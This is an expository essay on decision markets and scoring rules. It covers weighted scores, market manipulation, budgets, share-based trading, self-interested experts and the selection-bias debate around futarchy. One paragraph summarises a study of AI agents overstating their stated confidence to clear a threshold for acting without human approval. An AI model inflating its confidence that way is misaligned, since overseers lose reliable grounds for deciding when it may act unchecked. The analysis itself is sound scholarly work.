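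2(q₁p₁ + q₂p₂) − q₁² − q₂² = p₁² + p₂² − (q₁ − p₁)² − (q₂ − p₂)².

Honesty is strictly best, although the payment contains no visible division. The rule's own denominator, q₁ + q₂, does that work.

Suppose an agent believes that actions 1 and 2 would succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1 but reports zero for action 2. The principal will then certainly take action 1, so the report about action 2 can never be checked against an outcome. The lie still lowers the agent's expected payment by 0.01. It raises the chance of a success from about 0.53 to 0.6, because the weak action is never taken, but it lowers the payment for a success from 1.03 to 0.84.

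Such exceptions are rare. For a sole agent, the payment must have the same form as before, and G must also have zero slope in an action's forecast wherever the report gives that action no chance of selection. If G is strictly convex and the other forecasts are fixed, the slope can be zero only where G is lowest as that forecast varies, so at most one forecast for an action can exclude it. Chen and Kash's payment uses G = q₁² + q₂², which is lowest at zero, so the principal can drop an action whose forecast is zero. The Brier curve is lowest at 1/2, so with it the principal could drop an action only if its forecast were exactly 1/2, which would be useless.

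Chen and colleagues show this rarity by proving that the reports that give some action no chance of selection are nowhere dense, which means that every region of possible reports, however small, contains a smaller region with no such reports. If these reports were dense in some region, G would have to be flat in one direction across it, which is impossible for a strictly convex function. Under the proportional rule, raising a forecast from zero to 0.001 is enough to give the action a chance again. Chen and colleagues doubt that this freedom to exclude actions will be of much practical use.

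### What a market adds

Chen and Kash's proportional rule also shows why a payment that works for a sole agent can fail in a market. Suppose the public forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7, and the next agent, who expects to trade last, agrees with both. The agent should leave them unchanged and earn nothing, but Chen and Kash find that it does better by moving both to 0.75.

Doing so lowers the agent's expected score from 1.130 to 1.125. But a market pays the agent the difference between its score and that of the old forecasts. Because the principal now takes the two actions with equal probability, the expected score of the old forecasts falls from 1.130 to 1.120, so the agent gains 0.005 in expectation. Another agent with the same beliefs would have no reason to undo the change, so the market would settle on forecasts that make the two actions look equally good.

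In an ordinary prediction market the old forecast's score is out of the agent's hands, and subtracting it is harmless. Here the agent can influence that score through the choice of action. This is why a strictly proper pair must make the expected score of every forecast, including forecasts that other agents made earlier, independent of the selection probabilities. Inverse-probability weighting does so. The principal pays an agent who revises a forecast from r to q

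[s(q, x) − s(r, x)]/d,

where d is the probability that the action had under the final forecasts. Under weighted Brier rewards, moving 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.75 would cost the agent 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

The weighting also removes the incentive to manipulate the energy market. The public forecasts were 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, but the last agent put solar's chance of profit at only 1/3. Suppose the company builds the leading option with probability 0.9. If the agent corrects the solar forecast honestly, wind leads, and the company has a 0.1 chance of building solar. If solar is built, the agent gains 3.33 if it makes a loss and loses 3.33 if it makes a profit. The agent's expected payment is 0.1 × (2/3 − 1/3) × 3.33, or 0.111, which is the full value of the correction. If the agent also reports a zero chance of profit for wind, solar leads and the agent still expects 0.111 from the solar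 forecast, but it expects to lose 0.16 on wind.

An agent who trades early cannot know d, because later agents may still change the forecasts. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, point out that the agent does not need to know d, as long as it trusts the rule to have full support. They also translate the scheme into shares, which most traders find more familiar than scores. A solar share pays 1/d if the company builds solar and makes a profit, and nothing otherwise. The share is worth d × 1/3 × 1/d = 1/3 to an agent who believes that solar has a 1/3 chance of a profit, whatever d turns out to be, so its price can serve as a forecast. The buyer gets no refund if the company builds wind instead, but because it pays in advance, it can never lose more than the purchase price.

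Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this equivalence. If the payment varies smoothly with the forecasts, every strictly proper decision market offers agents the same expected payments as a set of ordinary prediction markets, one for each action, in which every outcome is observed.

### Why the results assume myopic agents

Ordinary prediction markets do not guarantee honest reports from an agent who trades more than once, and dividing scores by the chance of selection cannot give a decision market better incentives than an ordinary prediction market has.

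Under weighted Brier rewards, the earlier agent who believes 2/3 for solar when the public forecast is 1/2 still expects 1/36, about 0.028, from an honest revision. Suppose it instead lowers the forecast to 1/3, a second agent takes this as bad news and lowers it further to 1/4, and the first agent then raises it to 2/3. By its own estimate, the first agent loses 0.083 on the false move and gains 0.174 on the correction, for a total of about 0.090. The extra 0.0625 over honest revision comes from the misled agent. If nobody had traded in between, the first agent's two moves would have earned it exactly 1/36 by the same estimate, so lying increases its expected reward only if someone else acts on the lie.

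Assuming that agents are myopic rules out this strategy. The assumption restricts the early agents but not the last one, who has no later trade to prepare for. Chen and colleagues regard honesty in a single revision as necessary for a market to pool what its agents know, but do not claim it is sufficient. When each agent's information about one action is independent of the other actions, the existing results on forward-looking traders in prediction markets also apply. Chen and colleagues leave open what happens when the same information is relevant to several actions, as a forecast of electricity prices would be to both solar and wind.

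## What random choice costs and what it assumes

Random choice with weighted scores sometimes requires the principal to take the action that looks worse, and when it does, the principal owes the agent a large payment.

Suppose the agent believes that action 1 has a 0.6 chance of success and action 2 a 0.5 chance, and the principal takes action 2 with probability e. Compared with always taking action 1, this lowers the chance of success by e times the gap between the two chances, or 0.1e. Under the weighted Brier reward, the principal pays 0.75/e whenever the draw selects action 2.

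| e | Chance of success | Loss from random choice | Payment if the principal takes action 2 | Variance of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.599 | 0.001 | 75 | 54.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.5999 | 0.0001 | 750 | 560.8 |

Because the expected payment stays at 1.51, a risk-neutral principal with unlimited funds could make e as small as it liked and lose almost nothing. A principal that is risk-averse or has limited funds also has to consider the largest payment, which grows tenfold each time the loss is cut tenfold.

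The general formula, which divides only the part of the payment that depends on the outcome, reduces the variance to about 0.01 in every row. But this low variance is a special case, because the Brier curve is flat at a forecast of 1/2. If the agent believed that action 2 had a 0.25 chance of success and e were 0.001, a success on action 2 would lower the payment by 375 and a failure would raise it by 125.

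### The most that honesty can be worth

No payment formula avoids the trade-off entirely. Suppose the principal always pays between 0 and M, takes action 2 with probability e, and lets the forecast for action 2 affect the payment only when taking that action. A lie about action 2 that doesn't change the selection probabilities can then change the payment by at most M, and only in a fraction e of cases, so honesty about action 2 raises the agent's expected payment by at most eM.

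A payment rule could also let the forecast for action 2 affect what the agent earns on action 1, or affect e itself, but the limit would still hold on average. Consider two agents who agree about action 1 but believe p and p′ for action 2, and let e be the higher of the two probabilities that the principal takes action 2 after their honest reports. Under either report, both agents expect the same payment when the principal takes action 1, so their overall expected payments differ by at most eM|p − p′|. The first agent's loss from giving the second's report, plus the second's loss from giving the first's, equals the difference in their expected payments under one report minus the difference under the other. This sum is at most 2eM|p − p′|, so the average loss from lying is at most eM|p − p′|, which is no more than eM.

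Suppose a company will pay at most $1,000 and wants e to be 0.001. It has to scale the Brier reward so that a perfect forecast earns $1 before the reward is divided by e. Misstating action 2's chance by 0.1 then costs the agent one cent, which is probably too little to make the agent think about action 2 even for a moment.

Allowing negative payments widens the range and strengthens the incentive, but only if the agent can cover its losses.

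### Budgets and worst-case losses

In an ordinary prediction market with the Brier reward and an opening forecast of 1/2, the principal can lose at most 1/4. In a decision market, the most the principal can lose is 1/4 divided by the probability of selecting the action taken. Suppose the final forecast gives an action no chance of success, and the principal has a 0.01 probability of selecting it. If the principal does select it and it fails, the principal owes 25.

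Chen and colleagues prove that this happens in every strictly proper decision market. The worst-case loss has no limit unless the decision rule keeps each action's probability above some fixed floor for all forecasts. A principal who wants to lower the risk of taking bad actions must therefore accept a larger worst-case loss.

Chen and colleagues also work out that a principal with a fixed budget should take its preferred action as often as the budget allows, since the expected payment is the same under every rule with full support. For each action, the principal divides the largest payment it could owe before weighting by the budget. This gives the lowest probability it can assign to that action without exceeding the budget. The remaining probability goes to the preferred action. They call this rule approx-max.

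Suppose both forecasts start at 1/2 and end at 0.6 for action 1 and 0.3 for action 2. The largest unweighted payments are 0.09, if action 1 succeeds, and 0.16, if action 2 fails. With a budget of 2, the principal must give action 1 at least a 0.045 chance and action 2 at least a 0.08 chance, so it takes action 1 with probability 0.92. With a budget of 16, it could reduce action 2's chance to 0.01. With a budget of 0.2, the two minimum chances add up to 1.25, so no rule is affordable. The formula sets a minimum of zero for an action whose forecast never moved, so the principal must add a small chance for that action to keep full support.

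### Trading shares instead of scores

The division also exposes agents to large losses. Suppose the principal has a 0.01 probability of choosing an action. An agent who lowers the forecast for that action from 1/2 to 0 will owe 75 if the principal chooses it and it succeeds. The principal would have to demand a deposit of that size from anyone making this revision.

The shares that Wang and Pfeiffer propose make these deposits unnecessary, because buyers pay in advance. A winning share pays 1 divided by the action's chance of selection. Any change in the forecasts earns the same expected payment as with weighted log scores, but the actual payments can differ greatly.

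In one of their examples, a market opens with forecasts of 0.5 for both actions. A trader buys two success shares in action 1, which raises that forecast to 0.88, and one failure share in action 2, which lowers that forecast to 0.27. An automated market maker raises the price of a share as people buy it, and charges 1.43 for the first purchase and 0.62 for the second. If the principal then takes action 1 with probability 0.99, the trader's net payments are:

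| Result | Weighted scores | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 succeeds | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Action 1 fails | −1.45 | −2.05 |
| Action 2 succeeds | −62.01 | −2.05 |
| Action 2 fails | 37.99 | 97.95 |
| Expected, if the trader believes its forecasts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

With shares, the trader can lose at most the 2.05 it paid, compared with 62 under weighted scores. But it almost never makes a profit. Even when the likely action succeeds, as the trader predicted, it roughly breaks even, and nearly all its expected gain comes from the 1% chance that the principal takes action 2.

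The principal's largest payment in this example rises from 38 to 98, and the principal can't know this maximum before trading starts because nothing limits how many shares people buy. A trader who bought ten failure shares in action 2 would pay 9.31 and might collect 1,000. By contrast, with weighted log scores and a floor of 0.01, the principal could never lose more than 69 on either action.

Wang and Pfeiffer explain the difference by splitting a purchase of shares into a weighted score and a lottery ticket with an expected value of zero. Someone who buys one success share and one failure share in action 2 pays 1, leaves the forecast unchanged, and has a 1% chance of receiving 100. Traders or the principal can buy and sell such bundles to decide who bears the risk. If traders only sell shares to the principal, the principal's largest loss is known in advance and the traders must put up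 collateral. Outside insurers could take over the lottery for a fee, which would let the principal reduce the chance of bad actions further while keeping its losses predictable. In each arrangement, somebody must be able to pay an amount that grows as 1/e.

### Will the principal accept the draw?

Once the reports are in, the principal would rather ignore a draw that selects the worse action. Suppose a success is worth $1,000 to the company, the company pays the agent $1 per point of score, and e is 0.01. If the draw selects action 2, taking it instead of action 1 loses the company $100 on average. The company also owes the agent $75, rather than an average of about $0.77 for action 1. It would therefore save about $174 by quietly taking action 1.

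In the example of the manager choosing between two developers, Chen and colleagues write that a real commitment to risk hiring the slower one is "simply not credible behavior". They expect that decision markets will need a more credible design before anyone uses them in practice.

Watching the principal's choices is a slow way to check whether it draws honestly. An honest principal would choose the leading action 99% of the time, so seeing that choice once is little evidence either way. An agent would need to see about 300 decisions in a row without a bad action before it could reject, at the usual 5% level, the possibility that the principal was drawing honestly.

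A verifiable lottery would help with part of the problem. The principal could publish the selection probabilities after reading the reports and tie the choice to a public random number, such as the next day's national lottery result. It could then no longer redraw in secret or divide the score by a false probability. It could still refuse to carry out the chosen action, but everyone would see the refusal, so a contract could penalize it. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed $174. Such a penalty would not stop the principal from carrying out an unwanted action half-heartedly, and the agents' forecasts might not hold if it did.

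Uncertainty about other agents' reports can sometimes replace random choice. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), the agents report simultaneously, so none knows what the others have said. Each agent therefore thinks that any of the decisions might result, even though the principal applies a deterministic rule to the reports. Honest reporting is strictly best if the agents start from common beliefs and some technical conditions hold. A sole agent and the last agent in a sequential market have no such uncertainty.

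Another way to drop the lottery is to score the forecasts on something the principal will see whichever action it chooses. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suppose that the principal has its own noisy signal about an action, as a company might after a small pilot project. Agents forecast this signal and receive a proper score. The choice of action doesn't affect the score, so the principal can use the forecasts to pick the best action every time.

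In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the principal's signal is favourable with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An agent who believes that the action has chance p of succeeding therefore expects a favourable signal with probability (1 + p)/3, and the principal can calculate p from that forecast. Scoring the signal gives agents a weaker incentive to be honest than scoring the outcome would. Misstating p by 0.1 changes the forecast of the signal by only 0.033, so the agent's expected Brier reward falls by only a ninth as much. The agents also have to trust the principal to reveal its signal truthfully, although the principal could save money by lying. For a principal with no signal, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest getting one from an agent who receives a share of the profits, or from a pair of agents who are paid for agreeing with each other.

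### Agents who dislike risk

Chen and colleagues argue that risk neutrality is a reasonable assumption when rewards are relatively small. Weighted scores are small on average, but not when the draw selects an unlikely action.

Suppose the agent values a payment of w at √w, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The principal takes the leading action with probability 0.99 and tosses a coin if the forecasts tie. If the agent honestly reports 0.6 and 0.5, its expected payment is 1.51. About half of that comes from a 1% chance of receiving 75, which adds 0.01 × √75, or 0.087, to its expected utility. Its total expected utility is 0.952, the same as from a certain payment of 0.91.

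If the agent reports 0.54 for both actions, the principal tosses a coin to choose one and pays 1.58 after a success or 1.42 after a failure. The expected payment falls very slightly, to 1.505, but the agent's expected utility rises to 1.226, equivalent to a certain payment of 1.50. The agent would therefore much rather report a tie, which would lower the principal's chance of success from 0.599 to 0.55.

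The cancellation fails for an agent with square-root utility. If the principal takes an action with probability d and divides the score by d, the agent's expected utility from that action contains the factor d × 1/√d = √d, where a risk-neutral agent would have d × 1/d = 1. The selection probabilities therefore still affect the agent's expected utility, and an agent who expects similar scores on both actions wants those probabilities to be close to equal. It will report more doubt than it has about which action is better.

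Paying in lottery tickets, a remedy Hanson mentions, removes this distortion. The principal fixes a prize and lets the weighted score set the agent's chance of winning it. Each additional percentage point of that chance is worth the same to the agent, however it feels about money, so it again wants the highest average score. But the chance can't exceed 1 after the division, so the principal has to multiply every score by e first. At e = 0.01, an honest agent has only a 1.51% chance of the prize, and misstating one forecast by 0.1 lowers that chance by 0.01 of a percentage point. Lottery tickets are therefore subject to the same limit as before, with the prize in place of M.

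### Agents who care which action is taken

The agents so far have wanted nothing except their payment. Suppose instead that an agent owns land where the company would build its solar plant, and gains b if the company chooses solar. It believes that solar has a 0.5 chance of a profit and wind a 0.6 chance. The company builds solar with probability

1/2 + 0.4(q₁ − q₂),

where q₁ is the forecast for solar and q₂ the forecast for wind. This always lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so the rule has full support. Under weighted Brier rewards, each misstatement costs its square. Raising q₁ by a small amount t costs t² and brings in 0.4bt, so the best t is 0.2b, and the agent should lower q₂ by the same amount. If b is 0.25, it reports 0.55 for both. A stake worth a quarter of the highest unweighted score is enough to hide wind's advantage completely, and a larger one would put solar ahead.

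*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* derives the same kind of shift for AI agents whose stated confidence determines whether they may act without human approval. Under the Brier score, the overstatement is proportional to the value of acting freely divided by twice the weight on accuracy. If approval depends on a sharp threshold, an agent whose belief falls just short has a reason to report a confidence high enough to clear it. With a threshold of 0.8 and a belief of 0.7, doing so lowers the agent's expected score by only 0.01 times the weight on accuracy. The number of outcomes a principal needs to detect an overstatement grows with the inverse square of its size, so halving the overstatement roughly quadruples that number.

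Inverse-probability weighting doesn't help when the agent gains from an action itself, because the principal can divide only its own payment by the action's chance of being selected. The agent still benefits from making that action more likely.

However, if the principal knows how much the expert gains, it can subtract that amount from the payment. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and will get a small kickback if the mayor books the hall.

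Suppose the mayor books the hall if the reported chance of rain is at least 0.4. The forecaster believes the chance is 0.3, and the kickback is worth 0.05 on the scale of the Brier reward. Reporting 0.4 lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.01 but earns it the kickback. If the mayor deducts 0.05 from the forecaster's payment whenever she books the hall, the deduction cancels the kickback, and the forecaster does best by reporting 0.3.

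Boutilier calls such a payment a compensation rule. If the agent gains b(a, x) when the principal takes action a and the outcome is x, the principal pays

G(q) + G′(q)(x − q) − b(a, x),

where the first two terms are the proper scores from the tangent-line formula. He proves that every compensation rule that makes honesty a best policy has this form with a convex G, and that honesty is the only best policy exactly when G is strictly convex. A simpler scheme pays the forecaster 0.05 whenever the mayor chooses the park, to make up for the lost kickback. It leaves the forecaster with the same total whatever it reports, so there is no reason to lie but no reason to be accurate either.

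The forecaster may also refuse to take part. If the mayor scaled the Brier reward down to a maximum of 0.04, a forecaster who honestly reported a 0.5 chance of rain would earn an expected score of 0.03 and lose 0.05 to the deduction. To ensure that even a forecaster who suspects the mayor would book the hall without advice takes part, the mayor must make the expected score at least 0.05 for every belief. In general, the agent must expect at least as much from honesty as from getting its favourite action for free. Boutilier therefore advises principals to consult people whose interests are close to their own or whose stakes are small, unless the principals can make participation compulsory. When several agents have stakes, the subsidy grows with their number, unlike the cost of an ordinary market scoring rule.

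A principal will seldom know an agent's stake exactly. If it knows each gain to within a range of width δ and always deducts, for example, the midpoint, the agent can gain at most δ by lying. Under the Brier reward, a misstatement lowers the agent's expected reward by the square of the error, so the agent will not move its report by more than √δ. With δ = 0.01, this is 0.1. Such a lie matters only if it pushes the report across the mayor's threshold, so most do no harm. Near the threshold, the park and the hall are almost equally good, so she loses little by choosing wrongly there. Boutilier suggests a score that penalizes errors more heavily near the thresholds, especially where the wrong action would do more damage.

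He also suggests that a smoothly random choice could induce honesty without a deduction if the score is steep enough. The solar example gives reason to doubt this. A steeper score makes the misstatement smaller, but a small enough exaggeration still gains the forecaster more than it loses, as long as a higher forecast makes the preferred action more likely.

In Boutilier's model, the chance of rain is the same whether the ceremony takes place in the park or in the hall. The mayor sees the weather either way and can score the whole forecast, so she can always take the action that looks best. An energy company may have an adviser who gains b if it builds solar, and it will learn about solar only by building it. The company could pay the weighted score and deduct b whenever it builds solar. It should not divide the deduction by the chance of selection, because the adviser's gain isn't divided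 either. The deduction restores the incentive to report honestly for a risk-neutral adviser whose stake the company knows, provided that the company also takes whichever action the random draw selects.

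## Which probability is elicited: success given selection, or success caused by the action

So far the principal has chosen by applying a rule to the reports, sometimes with a lottery. Many principals also use knowledge that the agents lack. If the principal pays a score only when it takes an action, the agent does best by forecasting how often the action succeeds in the cases where the principal chooses it. That can be very different from how often the action would succeed if the principal took it in every case.

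### A principal who can see the conditions

Suppose an energy company is considering a wind farm. Conditions at the site are equally likely to be good or bad, and the farm makes a profit with probability 0.8 in good conditions and 0.2 in bad ones. The company has measured the wind and builds only if conditions are good. The agent knows all this except the results of the measurements. It earns the Brier reward if the company builds, and nothing otherwise.

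The agent earns money only in good conditions, so if it reports q it expects

1/2 × [0.84 − (q − 0.8)²].

Its best report is 0.8, which earns 0.42 on average, compared with 0.375 for a report of 0.5. But a company that built the farm regardless of the conditions would make a profit only half the time, since 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Statisticians write the first probability as P(success | action) and the second as P(success | do(action)), where "do" marks an action that someone takes regardless of circumstances. The two are equal if learning that the principal chose the action gives the agent no further information about whether it would succeed.

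The report of 0.8 is accurate, and it is useful to anyone who will keep building only in good conditions. It misleads someone who uses it for a different choice. A manager without the measurements might compare the 0.8 with a solar plant's 0.7 chance of a profit and build the wind farm, which would then have only a 0.5 chance of a profit.

The simplest remedy is to show the agent the measurements before it reports, so that it reports 0.8 or 0.2 depending on what they are. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a principal with private evidence, in a scheme where the agent recommends a single action.

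### Which lotteries restore the causal probability

Suppose the company cannot share its measurements. It tosses a coin 5% of the time to decide whether to build, and otherwise follows the measurements as before. It then builds with probability 0.975 in good conditions and 0.025 in bad ones.

Tossing the coin 5% of the time hardly helps if the company pays the plain Brier reward. Of the farms it builds, 97.5% are still in good conditions, so the agent's best report is 0.975 × 0.8 + 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.785. In general, if the company tosses the coin a fraction e of the time, the best report is 0.8 − 0.3e, which reaches 0.5 only if the company always tosses the coin and ignores its measurements.

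The company can solve this problem with inverse-probability weighting, dividing the score by 0.975 if it builds in good conditions and by 0.025 if it builds in bad ones. Good and bad conditions then count equally in the agent's expected payment, which matches how often they occur, and the best report is 0.5. The divisor has to be the probability of building that the company used after seeing its measurements. Dividing every score by 1/2, the overall chance of building, would double the payments but leave the best report at 0.785.

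The company could instead pay only when it tossed the coin. The coin toss is independent of the conditions, so the best report is again 0.5, and the company doesn't have to reveal which conditions it saw.

| How the company chooses | What it pays | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Builds only in good conditions | Plain score | 0.8 |
| Tosses a coin 5% of the time | Plain score | 0.785 |
| Tosses a coin 50% of the time | Plain score | 0.65 |
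| Tosses a coin 5% of the time | Score divided by the probability used | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin 5% of the time | Score only after a coin toss | 0.5 |

Both successful schemes rely on rare cases. With the coin-toss payments, the company pays the agent only 2.5% of the time, so it must multiply the score by 40 to give the same incentive as scoring every forecast.

### The objection to conditional markets

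Hanson's decision markets void bets on actions that nobody takes, so their prices estimate success given selection rather than success caused by the action. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection in 2015. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight (2022) illustrated it with a play-money market on nuclear war. The market put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Other prices gave a 5% chance of a declaration and a 6% chance of a launch overall, which imply a 5.4% chance of a launch without a declaration.

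The no-fly zone might cause the extra risk by bringing NATO and Russian aircraft into combat. But a declaration might also be evidence that NATO's leaders are aggressive and likely to do other dangerous things, in which case the two prices could differ even if the zone itself were harmless. Betting on outcomes that come well after the decision does not remove this possibility, because the leaders' temperament affects both the decision and the later outcomes.

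People still use such prices as advice. Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) estimates that Platner, a Democratic candidate, lowers his party's chance of winning by about ten percentage points compared with an unknown replacement. The estimate compares movements in two prices. For example, if news raises the chance of his withdrawal by 30 points and the Democrats' chance of winning by 3, the implied difference is 3/30, or ten points. As the post acknowledges, this assumes that the news affected the Democrats' chances mainly through his possible withdrawal. Trading the conditional contracts directly, as the post recommends, would avoid that assumption but not the selection problem. If party leaders would replace a candidate only when they had a strong substitute, the price of a win after a withdrawal would reflect the substitute's strength.

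Hanson does not deny any of this. He calls it decision selection bias, and Hanson recalls discussing it in a talk in October 1999. Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, gives the example of a company that may dismiss its chief executive. His version uses a continuous range of share values, but two equally likely cases are enough to show the effect:

| | Share value if dismissed | Share value if kept | Board's choice |
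|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 60 | 40 | Dismiss |
| Case 2 | 90 | 100 | Keep |
| Average | 75 | 70 | |

Averaged over the possible cases, the shares would be worth 75 if the board dismissed the executive and 70 if it kept him, so speculators who don't know which case holds should favour dismissal. But the board knows which case holds, and speculators know that it does. They therefore price the shares at 60 if the board dismisses him and 100 if it keeps him, which makes keeping him look much better.

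Hanson designed his example as a worst case, and after trying many other patterns of share values he concludes that the problem is rare. However, he tested simple geometric shapes rather than real decisions, and he says that theory has limits and that he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

He argues that the bias arises only when the decision uses information that the prices don't contain, so his main remedies aim to prevent that. The board can publish what it knows or let insiders trade, and it can announce exactly when it will decide, so that speculators don't have to worry that new information will change the choice later. Or the board can let the market prices determine the decision.

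### If the prices decide

If the market makes the decision, the board's private information no longer affects the choice, but other traders may have private information too. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight describes a market on two coins. The coin with the higher price will be tossed, and bets on the other will be voided. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails.

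A trader who expects others to find out whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails should pay close to $1 for a contract on heads. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, B will be tossed and the contract will pay. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. The trader therefore pays more for B than for A, even while believing that A is more likely to land heads.

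Dynomight also proves that no other payout formula can help as long as a low price cancels the bets. Suppose two traders each think that the market has a 50% chance of approving a project and that the project has an 80% chance of success if approved. One thinks it would succeed 20% of the time if rejected and the other 60%, so their overall estimates are 50% and 70%. Since bets are void when the project is rejected, both traders expect the same payment from any given bid, and no formula can make them bid differently from each other. The proof has the same structure as the earlier impossibility proofs, and like them it no longer applies once every action has some chance of being taken. Dynomight's earlier post suggests a payment that meets this condition, in which the principal acts on a low-priced proposal one time in ten and multiplies the stakes by ten.

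So8res, a reader of the 2025 post, gave the most direct reply. A trader can rely on others to have checked coin B only if someone else will decide whether B takes the lead. A trader whose own bid puts B ahead can't treat the high price as evidence that B is good. For example, if 50 cents is enough to have a coin tossed, a trader who accidentally bids a 40% coin up to 51 cents just before the market closes should sell. On this view, prices for actions that are unlikely to be chosen may be badly wrong, but the leading action must be worth its price to whoever put it in the lead.

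An experiment supports both sides. Bolton Bailey ran the two-coin market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. Before the reveal, traders priced B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. At the close, the prices were right, as Dynomight acknowledges.

Dynomight then proposed a harder version, in which each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns the truth about B. The market is equally likely to close before or after the truth comes out. If B leads while its type is unknown, it is tossed in the 50% of cases where the market closes first, and in another 29.5% where it turns out to be the good kind. It is tossed in 79.5% of all cases and lands heads in 59%, so a contract on B is worth about 74 cents. So8res's argument does not rule this out. A trader who pays 61 cents to push B into the lead loses 2 cents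 on average if the market closes before the truth comes out, but gains 39 cents if B turns out to be good.

In Dynomight's example, the error lowers the chance of success by only one percentage point when the market closes early, because the coins are almost equally good. The reduction can be much larger. If coin B had only a 45% chance of being the good kind, its contract would be worth 62 cents by the same calculation, and the market would still select it over the 60% coin.

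Hanson agrees that prices in both versions are biased and that using them naively would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to information arriving after traders set a price but before someone decides. For a decision that could come at any time, he proposes opening a new market just before each possible moment of choice, where the options are coin A, coin B or waiting. Bets on B would settle only if the toss took place immediately, before anyone could learn more, and B would be worth 59 cents.

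The two sides therefore disagree about whether a designer can keep new information from arriving between the price and the choice. Hanson believes this is usually feasible. Dynomight replies that markets exist because traders hold different information, so almost any trader would learn something about the outcome from the closing price. Hanson's remedy protects only the last prices before a decision, not those that people read a week earlier.

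### A statue that signals prosperity

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a market can create the bias even when it makes the decision itself. Its example is a wasteful proposal to build an enormous bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe the market would approve such a luxury only when the economy is strong, approval coincides with prosperity, so contracts that pay off after approval are worth more.

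Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and the country meets its welfare target with these probabilities:

| | Good times | Bad times | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statue | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| No statue | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The statue does harm in both good and bad times. But if it is approved only in good times and rejected only in bad times, the contract conditional on approval is worth 0.80 and the one conditional on rejection is worth 0.25, so the statue appears very beneficial.

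The essay assumes that approval is connected to good times, but this connection can undermine itself. If the contract for approval always has the higher price, the market approves the statue in bad times too. Approval is then not evidence about the economy, and the contract is worth only 0.50. The statue can still win if traders keep believing that rejection would signal bad times, because they will then price the contract for rejection at 0.25, and no rejection ever happens to prove them wrong.

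A wealthy trader who moves last could break this pattern by buying rejection contracts until their price passes 0.50. The market would then reject the statue, and the contracts would be worth 0.55. A small trader could not do this, because their rejection contracts would take effect only if other people had reasons to reject the statue, and those reasons might well be bad news about the economy. The essay is right that a trader would lose money by betting on the statue's true effect, but only if the trader is too small, or trades too early, to determine the choice.

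The essay's evidence from practice is weaker. It cites a study by Cowgill and Zitzewitz of a Ford market in which employees bet on whether customers would like new car features. The low-priced features turned out worse than their prices implied. The essay suggests that traders saw Ford's decision to test a feature as a sign that it was good. But Ford may also have cancelled the bets on features it never showed to customers, which would have left traders little reason to correct those prices.

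### Lotteries in a market

Hanson has also suggested making some decisions by lottery. The principal could roll two dice and, only if both show a one, decide by coin toss. Prices for bets that settle only in that case would be free of selection bias. Because adopting bad policies at random is harmful, he now suggests that the principal instead randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. He says this would give good estimates for rejection.

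A commenter asked whether the bets would have to depend on the random draw. The statue example shows that they would. Suppose a government builds the statue only in good times, and even then sometimes rejects it at random. Most rejections still happen in bad times, so a contract on all rejections is worth only about 0.28. A contract that pays only after a random rejection is worth 0.85, because random rejections happen only in good times. The contract on building is worth 0.80, so comparing these two contracts correctly shows that the statue does harm.

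*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that prices go back to measuring success given selection as soon as the principal acts on them, even if bets settle only after a coin toss. This is wrong for disinterested traders, because decisions made without the toss don't affect their winnings, so they have no reason to take those decisions into account.

The essay's better objection is that traders may have a stake in the decision. In its example, a contractor called Pork, Inc. bids for government work. The government picks the contractor by coin toss 1% of the time, and bets settle only in those cases. Otherwise, it chooses the contractor with the higher market price 80% of the time. By keeping its own price higher, Pork wins the contract this way in 79.2% of cases and risks its bets in only 0.5%. It could therefore afford to stake almost 160 times the value of the contract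 on false prices. An honest trader would have to tie up a similar sum to oppose it, with a 0.5% chance of profit.

If the government multiplied the stakes by 100, Pork would lose as much on average by keeping a price wrong as in a market where bets always settled, and honest traders would earn as much by correcting it. But Pork and the honest traders would all need a hundred times as much money to cover their possible losses. A government with a hundred similar contracts to award could announce that it would settle the bets on only one of them, drawn at random. Honest traders could then pledge the same money in all hundred markets, because they could lose it in only one.

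## Asking for one recommendation and paying in shares of the result

Weighted scores make an agent honest about every action, but only if the principal sometimes takes an action it does not want. A principal who only needs to know which action is best, and how likely it is to succeed, can instead ask the agent to recommend one action and forecast its chance of success. The principal always follows the recommendation and pays according to the forecast and the outcome. Asking for a forecast of every action and applying the max rule is equivalent, because the agent can make any action rank first by lowering its forecasts for the others.

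The aim is then a quasi-strictly proper payment, which has to be strict only about the chosen action. The Brier and log scores don't meet this requirement under the max rule, but some other payments do.

### Success has to pay more than failure

Once the agent has chosen an action, it faces an ordinary forecasting problem, so the payment must follow the tangent-line formula, s(q, x) = G(q) + G′(q)(x − q). As before, G must never fall as the chance of success rises. If G is strictly convex, never falling is enough to make the agent recommend the best action, because a strictly convex curve has no flat stretches.

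Setting x to 1 and then to 0 shows what this condition means for the agent:

s(q, 1) − s(q, 0) = G′(q).

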